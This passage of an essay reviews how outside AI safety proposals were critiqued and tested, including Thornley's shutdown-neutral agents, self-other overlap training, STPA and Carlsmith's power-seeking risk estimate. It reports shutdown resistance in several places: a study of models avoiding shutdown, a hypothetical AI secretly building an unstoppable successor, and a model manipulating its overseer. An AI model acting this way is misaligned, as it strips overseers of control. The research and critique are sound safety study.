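The weak point is the 80% prediction, because a group whose work really was poor could make the same prediction and have good reason to believe it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, went further in comments he wrote before the reviews. He expected the most useful safety ideas to be so simple that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that", and he regarded difficult-looking results as a sign that MIRI was still confused. He may be right about how good ideas look afterwards. But on this view, a reviewer who calls a paper easy hasn't really criticised it, and it is hard to say what an unfavourable review would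 look like.

Soares's more specific predictions are better evidence. He predicted that reviewers would say the paper on delays missed obvious simplifications, and explained that most of these would change the problem MIRI was trying to solve. An adviser then made much the same complaint. Anyone who knows the mathematics can check Soares's explanation without trusting MIRI's opinion of itself. An outsider who expects to be misunderstood could also write down the likely misunderstanding and an answer to it before sending the paper out.

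### One very good review

*Inductive Coherence* gives probabilities that respect logical relations between statements, while the paper on delays gives probabilities that follow observed patterns. Soares agreed that neither was compelling alone. MIRI was interested in the conflict between the simple ways of doing these two things. Attempts to combine the two led to logical induction, the confidential fifth result.

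One external reviewer wrote that the paper on delays wouldn't lead to significant future work, but according to MIRI it had already led directly to logical induction. The reviewer couldn't have known this, because MIRI had kept that result confidential and submitted the earlier papers separately. Soares had told Beckstead beforehand that he thought of the two papers as a single result. It would probably have been fairer to give the same reviewers both papers and a page on how they fitted together.

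In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its budget. That is $1.25 million a year, a little less than the sum it had decided against in 2016. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone similarly qualified who was as excited about MIRI's work. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Its advisers' views still left it sceptical on balance, but it was more confident than before that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

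A philosopher of science objected to the new grant on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*. The grant was more than seven times the size of the first, but its published explanation was far shorter and relied largely on one anonymous review. When she asked for the reasoning, Open Philanthropy replied that it didn't have permission to share the reviewer's identity or arguments. About two years after the logical induction paper appeared online, no peer-reviewed journal had published it. She thought that a panel of experts should assess such projects, that applicants' publication records should count, and that an open call would find better projects.

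She was right about the secrecy, because a funder can protect a reviewer's name and still publish a summary of the argument, as Open Philanthropy had done in 2016. Relying on one enthusiast is also risky when earlier reviewers were unimpressed. With the invented numbers above, valuable work would get exactly one good review out of ten about 27% of the time, and worthless work about 32% of the time. So if only one reviewer in ten is enthusiastic, the chance that the work is valuable is about 46%, well below the 80% chance after one good review considered alone.

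But this calculation assumes that all the reviewers were equally qualified and read the same thing. Open Philanthropy thought this reviewer was unusually well qualified, and the earlier external reviewers hadn't seen logical induction. Her proposal to count publication records would also have made it harder to fund any group working outside the usual journals. A panel of three, with a published summary of their reasons, would have met most of her objections without making those groups harder to fund.

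### Where the programme stands now

MIRI itself now publishes mostly on other subjects. Its publication list for 2024 and 2025 is largely about AI governance, including the technical requirements for halting dangerous AI development. This change of priorities doesn't mean that MIRI judged the mathematics to be wrong or useless.

Other people still value this kind of work, and the Alignment Journal welcomes it. Garrabrant and Soares later took part in the prize contests, as a winner and a judge, and are no longer outsiders to alignment. But the advisers' doubts about whether the pair's old programme would help with neural networks remain largely unanswered.

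### A philosopher referees functional decision theory

MIRI also tried to publish in philosophy, specifically in decision theory, which studies what a rational agent should choose. The most popular version, causal decision theory, judges each option by what it would cause. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, judges each option by what choosing it would indicate about the world. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third approach, in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

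The difference matters when somebody has predicted your choice. Suppose you see two transparent boxes, one with $1,000 in it and the other with either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the second box only if she expected you to leave the $1,000. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, since the money is already there and you will get $1,000 more. But people who always take both average $11,000, while people who always take only the second average $990,000. Under functional decision theory, you should take only the second box.

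Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and later published much of his report. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he kept his disagreement with the theory separate from his reasons for not accepting the paper. He thinks the theory gives "insane recommendations". For example, if you could avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer, functional decision theory would tell you to refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed. He admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its intuition to the other, and says he is rarely convinced even by papers that journals publish.

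Schwarz thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, poorly connected to earlier work and weakly argued, so he recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it because it had already been through one round of revisions and still had serious problems. Schwarz notes that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

Some of the problems he pointed out would be easy to fix. The paper didn't mention similar theories by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, and it presented disputed criticisms of the rival theories as if most experts accepted them. It also switched between describing what would happen if you took one box and what would happen if the theory recommended taking one box.

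A harder problem is that the theory requires reasoning from impossible suppositions. If the function outputs "take one box", then it is mathematically false that it outputs "take both", just as $2+2=5$ is false. In ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood, so supposing that the function outputs "take both" implies both that the second box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. The theory needs another way to work out what would follow, and the paper doesn't provide one.

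Yudkowsky and Soares had flagged this as the main open question for their theory. Soares had also told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that reasoning about such alternatives seemed to require probabilities for mathematical statements, the subject of *Inductive Coherence*. Schwarz, the referee, agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares about what was missing but disagreed about whether a theory with that gap was ready to publish. His position seems reasonable, because they claimed that their theory outperformed its rivals.

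Schwarz also questioned that claim. People who follow functional decision theory may face blackmail less often, but when they do face it, they come off worse than people who pay. He would rather build an agent that follows causal decision theory and has enough pride to refuse blackmailers. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulated competition between the three theories and reported that functional decision theory did well. This result supports the theory less than it might seem to, because Schwarz had already granted that selfish agents might do better over a lifetime by following it, but he denies that this makes each of their choices rational.

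Most of the public defence came from readers. In the LessWrong discussion *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, one reader argued that the blackmail case is impossible, because a blackmailer who can predict a refusal would never make the threat. Another answered that real blackmailers make mistakes, and that the paper recommends refusing even when the prediction is imperfect. A third suggested that you might be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's calculations, in which case refusing protects the real you. Someone replied that if the theory depends on this idea, the paper should have said so, and that philosophers could hardly be blamed for missing it.

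A second detailed critique, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, observed that many people in the LessWrong community take the theory very seriously while academic decision theorists do not. But in 2020 a leading philosophy journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*, published "Cheating Death in Damascus". In it, Soares and Benjamin Levinstein, an academic philosopher, presented functional decision theory and argued for it with new examples.

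## Which ideas from other disciplines were tested, and what did the tests find?

MIRI's reviewers mostly had to judge proofs and arguments on paper. Some proposals from other disciplines make claims that researchers can also test on a working AI system. Four of these proposals come from philosophy, cognitive neuroscience, Buddhist thought and aerospace engineering. The one from philosophy has by far the fullest record of criticism and experiment.

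### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who won the largest of the 2023 AI Alignment Awards, wanted an AI agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, never tries to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The shutdown problem*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems. They suggest that agents meeting some harmless-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

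His forum post of the same year, also called *The Shutdown Problem*, gives a simpler version. Suppose an AI earns money for its owner and prefers a long run that earns $3 to one that earns $2. A short run ends early because somebody pressed the shutdown button. If the AI values the short run exactly as much as the $2 long run, it must prefer the $3 long run to the short one. So it can be neutral between the short run and at most one of the long runs. Whenever it prefers a long run to the short one, it has a reason to keep people away from the button.

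This argument assumes that the AI's preferences are complete, meaning that if it has no preference between two options, it values them equally. People's preferences aren't always complete. If you are choosing between two envelopes with three dollar bills in each, one more bill in either will decide it. But if you can't choose between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown, an extra $500 a year for the accountant may not decide it. Thornley calls this a preferential gap and proposes training AI agents to have one between every pair of runs that end at different times. The agent could still prefer $3 to $2 when both runs end at the same time, so it would have a reason to do its work well.

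An agent rarely knows when somebody will shut it down, so it has to choose between risks. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone or put some effort into blocking it.

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Earnings if early | Earnings if late | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 90% | $1 | $3 | $1.20 |
| Block | 10% | $0 | $2 | $1.80 |

An agent that maximises its average earnings will block the shutdown button, but an agent with no preference about when it is shut down will leave the button alone. Blocking only makes a late shutdown more likely, and it earns the agent a dollar less whether shutdown comes early or late.

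In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proved that such gaps, together with some other conditions, imply that the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each shutdown time is. If it gives the two times equal weight, it adds up the earnings, which makes 4 for leaving and 2 for blocking. Thornley was still revising the paper in July 2026.

### Would the gaps last?

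John Wentworth, one of the contest's judges, called Thornley's entry excellent but thought that an AI would close its own gaps. The argument came from a discussion he'd had over a year earlier, and he and David Lorell worked it out in *Why Not Subagents?* with an example about pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They share one pizza, and either can veto any swap that strangers offer them.

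John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They would do better with a contract in which each gives up a veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities well, they end up with anchovy as often as before, and with pepperoni in some cases where they would have been stuck with mushroom. The pair has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings, and it gains by closing the gap. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that an AI with gaps would have a reason to rewrite itself in the same way, and that anyone who wanted to use gaps for safety would have to answer this argument.

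In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen proposed that an agent with incomplete preferences look ahead at whole plans and never pick one that is worse than another plan it could have picked earlier. He had discussed drafts with both Wentworth and Thornley. He proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even though its preferences stay incomplete. The agent may still look as if it has made up its mind. If a mule that can't compare hay with water starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't acquired a general preference for hay.

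Petersen's result is weaker when the agent meets options it had not imagined, because he could then only put a limit on how far the gaps close. His theorems also assume an agent that already follows his rule, so they don't show whether training would produce one. Still, he answers the claim that incomplete preferences must be self-defeating with proofs that a critic can check.

Thornley also asked for feedback on his forum post, *The shutdown problem*, and a reader posted a time-limited but detailed review in the comments. The reviewer described an AI that wants paperclips and secretly builds a successor that nobody can switch off. Secrecy helps the AI avoid shutdown, but Thornley's agent should see no reason to spend resources on that. However, secrecy also prevents opposition from people who would fight the successor if they knew about it. The AI therefore does better by hiding its work,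 even if it takes it as given that nobody will shut it down before the work is finished. The reviewer called this a worst-case counterexample, much like the ones ARC used in its contest.

Thornley answered that an AI which worked openly and wasn't shut down would have learned that people were more cooperative than it thought, which might make openness the better choice. The reviewer found it very unclear why people would fail to shut down such an AI, and Thornley said he planned to think more about the problem. The problem remains. In the discussion of a later experiment, a defender of the proposal conceded that preferential gaps alone don't guarantee anything about new agents that an AI creates. Bradford Saad suggested in November 2025 that the gaps might also help against self-replication, according to the forum page that lists Thornley's posts.

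The two also disagreed about training. The reviewer thought that if developers could train this pattern of preferences in a laboratory and trust it to hold in the real world, they could do the same with honesty and wouldn't need the gaps. Thornley replied that trainers can't tell an AI that reports the truth from one that reports what the trainers believe, which is the problem ARC's contest was about, but they can easily observe how long an agent ran before it shut down. That seems a good reply about how to assign rewards, but the reviewer also doubted that the pattern would be natural enough for an AI to carry into unfamiliar situations, which only experiments can settle.

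### Training an agent to choose at random

Thornley counts an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, so researchers can train and measure a lack of preference. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) started with very simple agents in a gridworld, a small grid of squares where the agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. The run ends after a set number of moves unless the agent steps on a button that delays the end.

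The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier plays. Its reward for a coin of value $c$ is

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\times\frac{c}{m}$$

where $i$ is the number of the current play, $N$ is how many earlier plays had the same length as this one, and $k$ is the number of possible lengths. The most that the agent could have collected in a run of this length is $m$, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

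Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the agent, which can choose a long or a short run, has chosen the long run ten times in a row. On the eleventh play, its reward is multiplied by $0.9^{5}$, or about 0.59, for another long run and by $0.9^{-5}$, or about 1.69, for a short one. The agent would earn more by alternating, but it can't remember its last choice. The researchers proved that its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can in the time available, and the agents in the experiment learned to do this. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025, so this proposal has now passed peer review in machine learning as well as philosophy.

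In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), again including Thornley, moved on to neural networks. They trained agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 with new designs. The agents collected about three quarters of what was available in the time they had chosen, which was 11% or 18% better than agents with an ordinary reward did, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers had not expected an improvement and suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from relying too heavily on the training grids.

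*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later forum version, reports the results of training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the 2,048 training questions offered a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. On new kinds of task, the probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5% to 49% for Qwen and from 79% to 50% for Llama. Both models almost never chose a bad run.

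This result shows that the models learned what the researchers taught them. A more informative test used 500 questions of a different kind, in which a model could give something up to make a late shutdown more likely. This is similar to the choice of the agent that could block its shutdown button.

| Model | Average probability of paying, before | After | Questions where paying was the likeliest answer, before | After |
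|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

The training had not included any questions like these, so the result is evidence for Thornley's prediction that one behaviour leads to the other. Under Thornley's theory, a neutral agent never pays to delay shutdown. How close Qwen comes to this depends on how a developer runs the model. If Qwen always gave its most likely answer, it would almost never pay. If it picked answers at random according to their probabilities, and had a 30% chance of paying each time, then over ten independent choices it would pay at least once with probability $1-0.7^{10}$, or about 97%.

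Llama also overgeneralized from its training, becoming less likely to delay shutdown even when delaying was better for its task at every possible shutdown time. An earlier version of the experiment used questions that explicitly mentioned the model's ability to influence a human overseer. In that version, training reduced the rate at which a smaller Llama model manipulated the overseer from 91% to 47%.

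All of these were multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right answer may act differently when it has tools and a long task. The researchers plan to test agents that use computers. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), a paper that cites Thornley's work, presents a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a test of whether the agent accepts shutdown.

One objection from the forum would be hard to test with questions like these. A commenter imagined an agent that must decide, partway through a complicated task, whether to stop or continue for ten more steps. Under Thornley's reward, the agent would choose at random at the very beginning, rather than at that moment, and then plan carefully for the length it had picked. A bystander who sometimes pressed the button on a whim would ruin the plan, so the agent would have a reason to get rid of him. Thornley called this a good point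 and suggested watching the network's internal activity to catch agents that decide early, and training them directly to be undecided when the choice arrives. The coin-collecting grids have no bystander in them, so we can't tell from the agents' success there whether this would work.

### What does neutrality cost?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) questions whether Thornley's proposal is needed and whether it is worth its drawbacks. He points out that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that something has gone badly wrong, so an AI that cares at all about what people want might prefer to stop once asked.

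Thornley and colleagues had already objected that proposals of this kind need an AI with the goal of serving its user, and that giving it that goal seems to require solving alignment first. The gaps are meant as a failsafe for an AI that has learned the wrong goals. Thorstad thinks this exaggerates how wrong the goals would have to be. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants, but "he will not eat me". They disagree largely about whether an imperfectly trained AI would be mildly disobedient or indifferent to catastrophe, and none of the theorems bears on that.

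Thorstad also thinks the experimental evidence of resistance is thin. He discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Clearer instructions reduced the rate further, and nothing terrible would have happened if the models had carried on. But these models are more than a year old, so the study is weak evidence for or against resistance in newer models.

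His criticism of the price is more specific. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness as

$$\text{usefulness}=\sum_{l}\Pr(l)\times\frac{\text{coins collected in a run of length } l}{\text{most coins possible in that length}}$$

Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long run and gets 100. A neutral agent chooses between the runs with equal probability and averages 50.5, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score of 1 because it collects as many coins as possible in a run of either length. The loss has no upper limit, because the long run can be made more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from what people normally mean by usefulness. Their 11% and 18% improvements don't resolve Thorstad's objection, since they are calculated with the same measure.

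Thornley responds that agents in the real world choose between chances, not between runs of known length. There, they wouldn't decide about shutdown at random, and would only refuse to give anything up to change its timing. But Maximilian Snyder's example of four actions, from the same contest, shows that some drawback remains. Actions B and C both carry a 10% chance of shutdown, and B scores 9 on average while C scores 2. But B's scores with and without shutdown add up to 10, while C's add up to 12. An agent that gives the two cases equal weight therefore picks C, and prepares for a shutdown that probably won't happen. Thornley's rule allows other weights, but any fixed weights will sometimes be far from the real chances.

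The proposal could still be worthwhile, because a developer who seriously feared that an AI would resist shutdown might gladly accept a less effective one. But somebody should measure how much less effective the AI is at ordinary tasks before calling the difference small, and Cullen and colleagues list that as future work.

### Can a model learn to treat others as itself?

When you see someone else in pain, your brain responds in partly the same way as when you are in pain yourself. Neuroscientists call this self-other overlap and associate it with empathy. The software company AE Studio turned it into a training method in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024).

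The trainers give a language model one prompt that refers to the model and a matching prompt that refers to someone else. An invented example is "You want to find the keys" and "Sam wants to find the keys". Each prompt produces a pattern of numbers inside the network. The trainers measure the difference between the two patterns and adjust the network to reduce it. They hope that deception depends on keeping "what I know" apart from "what you believe", so that a model that represents the two more similarly will deceive less.

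The organisers of the 2017 prize had complained that people kept proposing empathy without saying how to build it. AE Studio's method is a much better answer to that than most, because it replaces empathy with a number that a computer can reduce. It also takes little time, as the researchers fine-tuned three models, five times each, in about 65 minutes altogether. They tested each version on 250 examples of a scenario in which a model could deceive, and used a standard set of conversation tasks to compare the models' general performance before and after fine-tuning.

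Counting deceptive answers can't show why a model gave fewer of them. The model might have become worse at tracking what other people know and believe, which would make it less able to deceive, but also less able to teach, correct a user's mistake or notice that somebody is lying. A general conversation test could easily miss this. A better check would put the trained model in situations where honesty requires knowing that another person believes something false.

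The model might also have learned a narrow habit. The training prompts came from three templates, and the researchers adapted the main deception test from a single written scenario. To show that the overlap itself matters, a tester would want to try very different kinds of deception, including cases where lying earns the model a reward, and to compare the model with one trained for the same time on plain examples of honest answers. If the second model did equally well, there would be little evidence that the idea from neuroscience had helped.

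Even a model with perfect overlap wouldn't necessarily be kind. It could treat your goals as its own, or it could assume that you share its goals. People who make that assumption about others can do a lot of harm with good intentions. A single measure of similarity doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

### Buddhist principles in a prompt

Ruben Laukkonen and co-authors start from contemplative traditions, mainly Buddhism. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes building four principles into AI.

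- **Mindfulness** is continuous attention to the system's own processes, so that it notices hidden sub-goals and biases.
- **Emptiness** means holding no objective so rigidly that nothing could change it.
- **Non-duality** means not seeing oneself as separate from others and in competition with them.
- **Boundless care** is an active wish to relieve suffering, which the proposal adds because the other principles may remove harmful drives without supplying good ones.

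Emptiness and Thornley's gaps are both meant to stop an AI from defending a goal no matter what. But Thornley says exactly which choices his agent would make, so a critic can look for a case where they go wrong. It is much less clear what choices an AI with emptiness would make. If it gave up a goal whenever a user argued against it, a clever user could talk it out of its safety rules. Otherwise, somebody has to say which arguments should make it give up a goal.

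Another claim in the proposal is that in a caring system "scaling intelligence and scaling compassion become synonymous". A more capable system may well understand suffering better, but a con artist can also understand suffering well without caring about it. Calling the two kinds of scaling synonymous assumes that the care will survive as capability grows, but the proposal needs a reason to expect this.

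Laukkonen and co-authors tested their Buddhist principles by writing them into prompts for existing models. This is quick and easy to repeat, but it tests the theory only weakly. A model's training data includes many texts about Buddhism and how wise, gentle people are supposed to talk, so a prompt about emptiness may work simply by getting the model to talk that way. A better test would compare it with a plain-English instruction of the same length to be careful and considerate, and perhaps with a prompt based on Stoic or Christian ethics. If they all worked equally well, the experiment would show that thoughtful prompts help, but not that Buddhist principles help more than others.

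If the Buddhist prompt did better, that would be useful to know, but it would only show an effect of wording. Under the theory, these principles should be part of how an AI understands the world, and a prompt is only an instruction that the next prompt may override. A closer test would be to train one model on the principles and another on ordinary good advice, then compare them on tasks that mention neither.

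### Who presses the button, and when?

Thornley studies whether an AI will let people stop it, but aerospace engineers would also ask whether people will know when to do so. Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, and John Thomas developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for questions like this. Engineers in several safety-critical industries took it up quickly, according to *From Silos to Systems* (2024). Its main idea is that accidents often happen when every part works as designed but the people, software and machines interact badly.

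An analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller gives commands to a process and gets feedback about it. The analyst works out how each command could be unsafe, looks for causes and writes requirements to rule them out.

In an invented example, an engineer called Priya supervises an AI agent that edits her company's databases. She can tell it to stop. Her feedback is a summary of its work that the agent writes every ten minutes. STPA covers four ways her command could lead to an accident.

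| How the command goes wrong | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't give it when needed | The agent copies customer records to an outside server | Its summary leaves out the copying |
| She gives it when it does harm | The agent stops halfway through moving the payroll records | Nothing tells her that a move is under way |
| She gives it too late | The agent deletes a table before she reacts | Summaries arrive only every ten minutes |
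| It doesn't last long enough | The agent starts again overnight | The stop expires when her shift ends |

An agent that always accepted shutdown could still cause all four accidents. The remedies are mostly simple and easy to add, such as a log that the agent can't edit, a warning before long operations, and a stop that stays in force until somebody lifts it. Drawing the loop would also have shown Tom, the engineer with the harm score, that the weak point in his plan is how it measures harm.

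In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. He used it to list unsafe control actions and found that it can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. He recommends adding STPA to existing practices such as model evaluations and emergency procedures, and notes that frontier AI companies don't describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards.

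These claims are modest and plausible. Stronger evidence would come from giving the same AI system to several teams, some using STPA and some not, and counting the serious hazards each team found. Finding a hazard also doesn't show how likely it is, and an analyst can list only the commands and feedback that appear in the diagram.

AI is harder to analyse with STPA than aircraft are. *From Silos to Systems* observes that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash. People agree much less about harm from AI, and the relevant controllers include data teams, executives, users and regulators as well as the person at the keyboard. These differences are a reason to adapt the method, but Priya's company could already use it as it stands.

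### What got them a hearing

Thornley's theorems gave critics definite assumptions to attack. Wentworth, an insider, wrote that he had left the question of incomplete preferences alone for over a year, until Thornley's contest entry made him "a lot more interested". He was interested enough to write up the most serious objection to the proposal, and Petersen replied with his own theorems. Thornley also found co-authors who could train neural networks, and he now describes himself as working on alignment.

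Even so, he had trouble getting readers. He asked publicly why his forum post had drawn so little engagement. One person answered that the summary never explained in plain English why an agent that didn't care about time wouldn't care about being shut down. Another suggested splitting the post in two, saying that "50 min read" had put people off. His 2025 paper got 18 points and no comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, according to the page of Thornley's posts. The theorems probably made the idea worth an expert's time, but they also made it harder for other readers to understand.

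AE Studio's test takes about an hour to run, and a sceptic can run it without accepting any neuroscience. Laukkonen's prompts are even easier to try, but their results are harder to interpret. STPA already had a track record in other industries, so Mylius only had to argue that it suited AI. An outsider with no theorem or famous method can most easily copy AE Studio, by finding the smallest part of the idea that somebody could test in an afternoon.

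We can't infer from these four cases how often ideas from other disciplines succeed. They are on record because somebody tested them, and in Thornley's case because critics wrote down their objections. Most proposals that nobody answers leave only an unread preprint or a rejected forum post, if anything. The published record could look the same whether outsiders had made eight proposals as good as these or 400, though the chance of a test would be 50% in the first case and 1% in the second.

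## How can outsiders criticise the field's own ideas, and who has to answer?

A critic can correctly point out a mistake in someone else's safety plan without offering an alternative, and this is often less work than writing a full proposal. But someone has to read the criticism, preferably someone who is obliged to answer it. Funders, researchers, companies and governments have all invited criticism of ideas about AI risk, on very different terms.

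### Prizes for disagreeing with the funder

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the MIRI reviews, offered prizes for essays raising points it had missed that might change its mind about when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions. Six shared $225,000. The average prize, $37,500, was over four times the average main prize in that year's AI Alignment Awards.

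One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an argument from economics. They concluded that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years. People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In either case there would be fewer lenders and more borrowers, so interest rates would rise. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

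$$r\approx\rho+\delta+\gamma g$$

where $\rho$ is people's impatience, $\delta$ is the yearly chance that everyone dies, $g$ is expected growth in consumption, and $\gamma$ measures how fast extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5%, $\gamma$ is 1 and nobody expects to die. Ordinary growth of 1.5% a year then gives an interest rate of 2%. If investors expected AI to raise growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 30.5%. Even if that growth came only in the last ten of the next 30 years, the rate would average 11.5% over the whole period. Ordinary growth with a 10% yearly chance of extinction would give a rate of 12%. In early 2023, long-term American rates were below 2% after inflation, so investors apparently expected neither such rapid growth nor such a high risk of extinction.

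The obvious reply is that investors may be wrong. Market prices are usually trusted because people who know better bet against a wrong price and move it, but that reason is weak here. A bet on higher interest rates pays only when other investors come to agree, which could take many years, and the winnings are worthless if everyone dies, so few people would stake much on it. This makes interest rates a poorer guide to when AI will arrive, but anyone who expected AI soon still had to explain why so many people with money at risk seemed to disagree.

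The judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays. Schukraft wrote that they sometimes liked a crisp argument for a conclusion they rejected, and that another panel could reasonably have picked other winners. He didn't name any estimate or grant that the essays had changed, and nobody at Open Philanthropy had to publish a reply.

He also announced a separate $75,000 award for what Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The award went to a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, that wasn't a contest entry. Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, though it later recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research.

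### A report and its reviewers

In April 2021, Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument, a central one in the field, into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps held. This let critics challenge each step separately.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents (65%).
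2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive (40%).
4. Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has lost control altogether (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx5\%$$

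Open Philanthropy then solicited reviews. Carlsmith posted them in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), with some of his replies in the text, and kept adding to the collection until 2023. His list eventually included twelve reviewers, at least four of them academic philosophers, so people from outside machine learning could be asked to review. An economist also wrote a review but declined to have it published in that format.

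The reviewers' estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of MIRI. The reviewers had read the same report and answered the same questions, so the size of their disagreement is a good reason not to treat any one expert's number as the field's answer.

Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* praised the report as clear and well reasoned but called its 5% estimate "much too low". One of his objections was to dividing the risk into six steps. Multiplying the probabilities makes the total fall quickly, and even 80% for every step gives only 26%. People seldom feel sure enough to write 98%, so almost any danger looks unlikely when it is divided into enough steps. Soares thought it more natural to count the many separate ways things could go wrong. A sceptic can answer that leaving out steps would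 be a worse mistake if the catastrophe needs all six.

This objection seems to have had some effect. When the forecasting company Good Judgment later surveyed 21 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) about the report, it included an extra question about this problem. Carlsmith also raised his own estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, though it is unclear how much the reviews influenced him.

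A stranger couldn't have joined this exercise, but anyone with an objection to the argument can check whether one of the twelve reviewers has already made it and how Carlsmith responded.

### Volunteers

AI-Plans is a website where anyone can post an alignment plan or criticise one. In an appeal for $10,000, mostly to pay developers, its organisers said they had collected more than 180 plans and held two "Critique-a-Thons", in which experts judged written criticisms without seeing who wrote them. The first drew over 40 entries and the second over 70. They wrote that entries had grown by 75% "with each round", but there had been only one increase, from the first round to the second.

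They also reported interest from researchers at DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, and said people had used the site to find papers and get feedback. All of this comes from the people asking for the money, who named no plan that an author had changed or dropped because of a criticism. A plan's author has no duty to respond and may not know the criticism exists. A count of how many authors wrote back would be more informative.

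The site may help the critics more than the plans. Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist, took part in the first event and later became one of the project's advisers. Someone like Ruth, the philosopher with the essay on promises, could get an expert's opinion of her reasoning there without an endorser or a preprint.

### Reporting a fault in a product

Critics can more easily make a company answer when they can show a flaw in its product. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors to help independent researchers do this. The proposal includes a standard form for reporting flaws, a promise from companies not to sue people who test in good faith, and rewards for useful reports. It also includes a central office that would pass each report to every company affected, because a flaw in one AI system often exists in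 others.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The policies often covered data theft and similar problems, but they covered jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) only 27% of the time.

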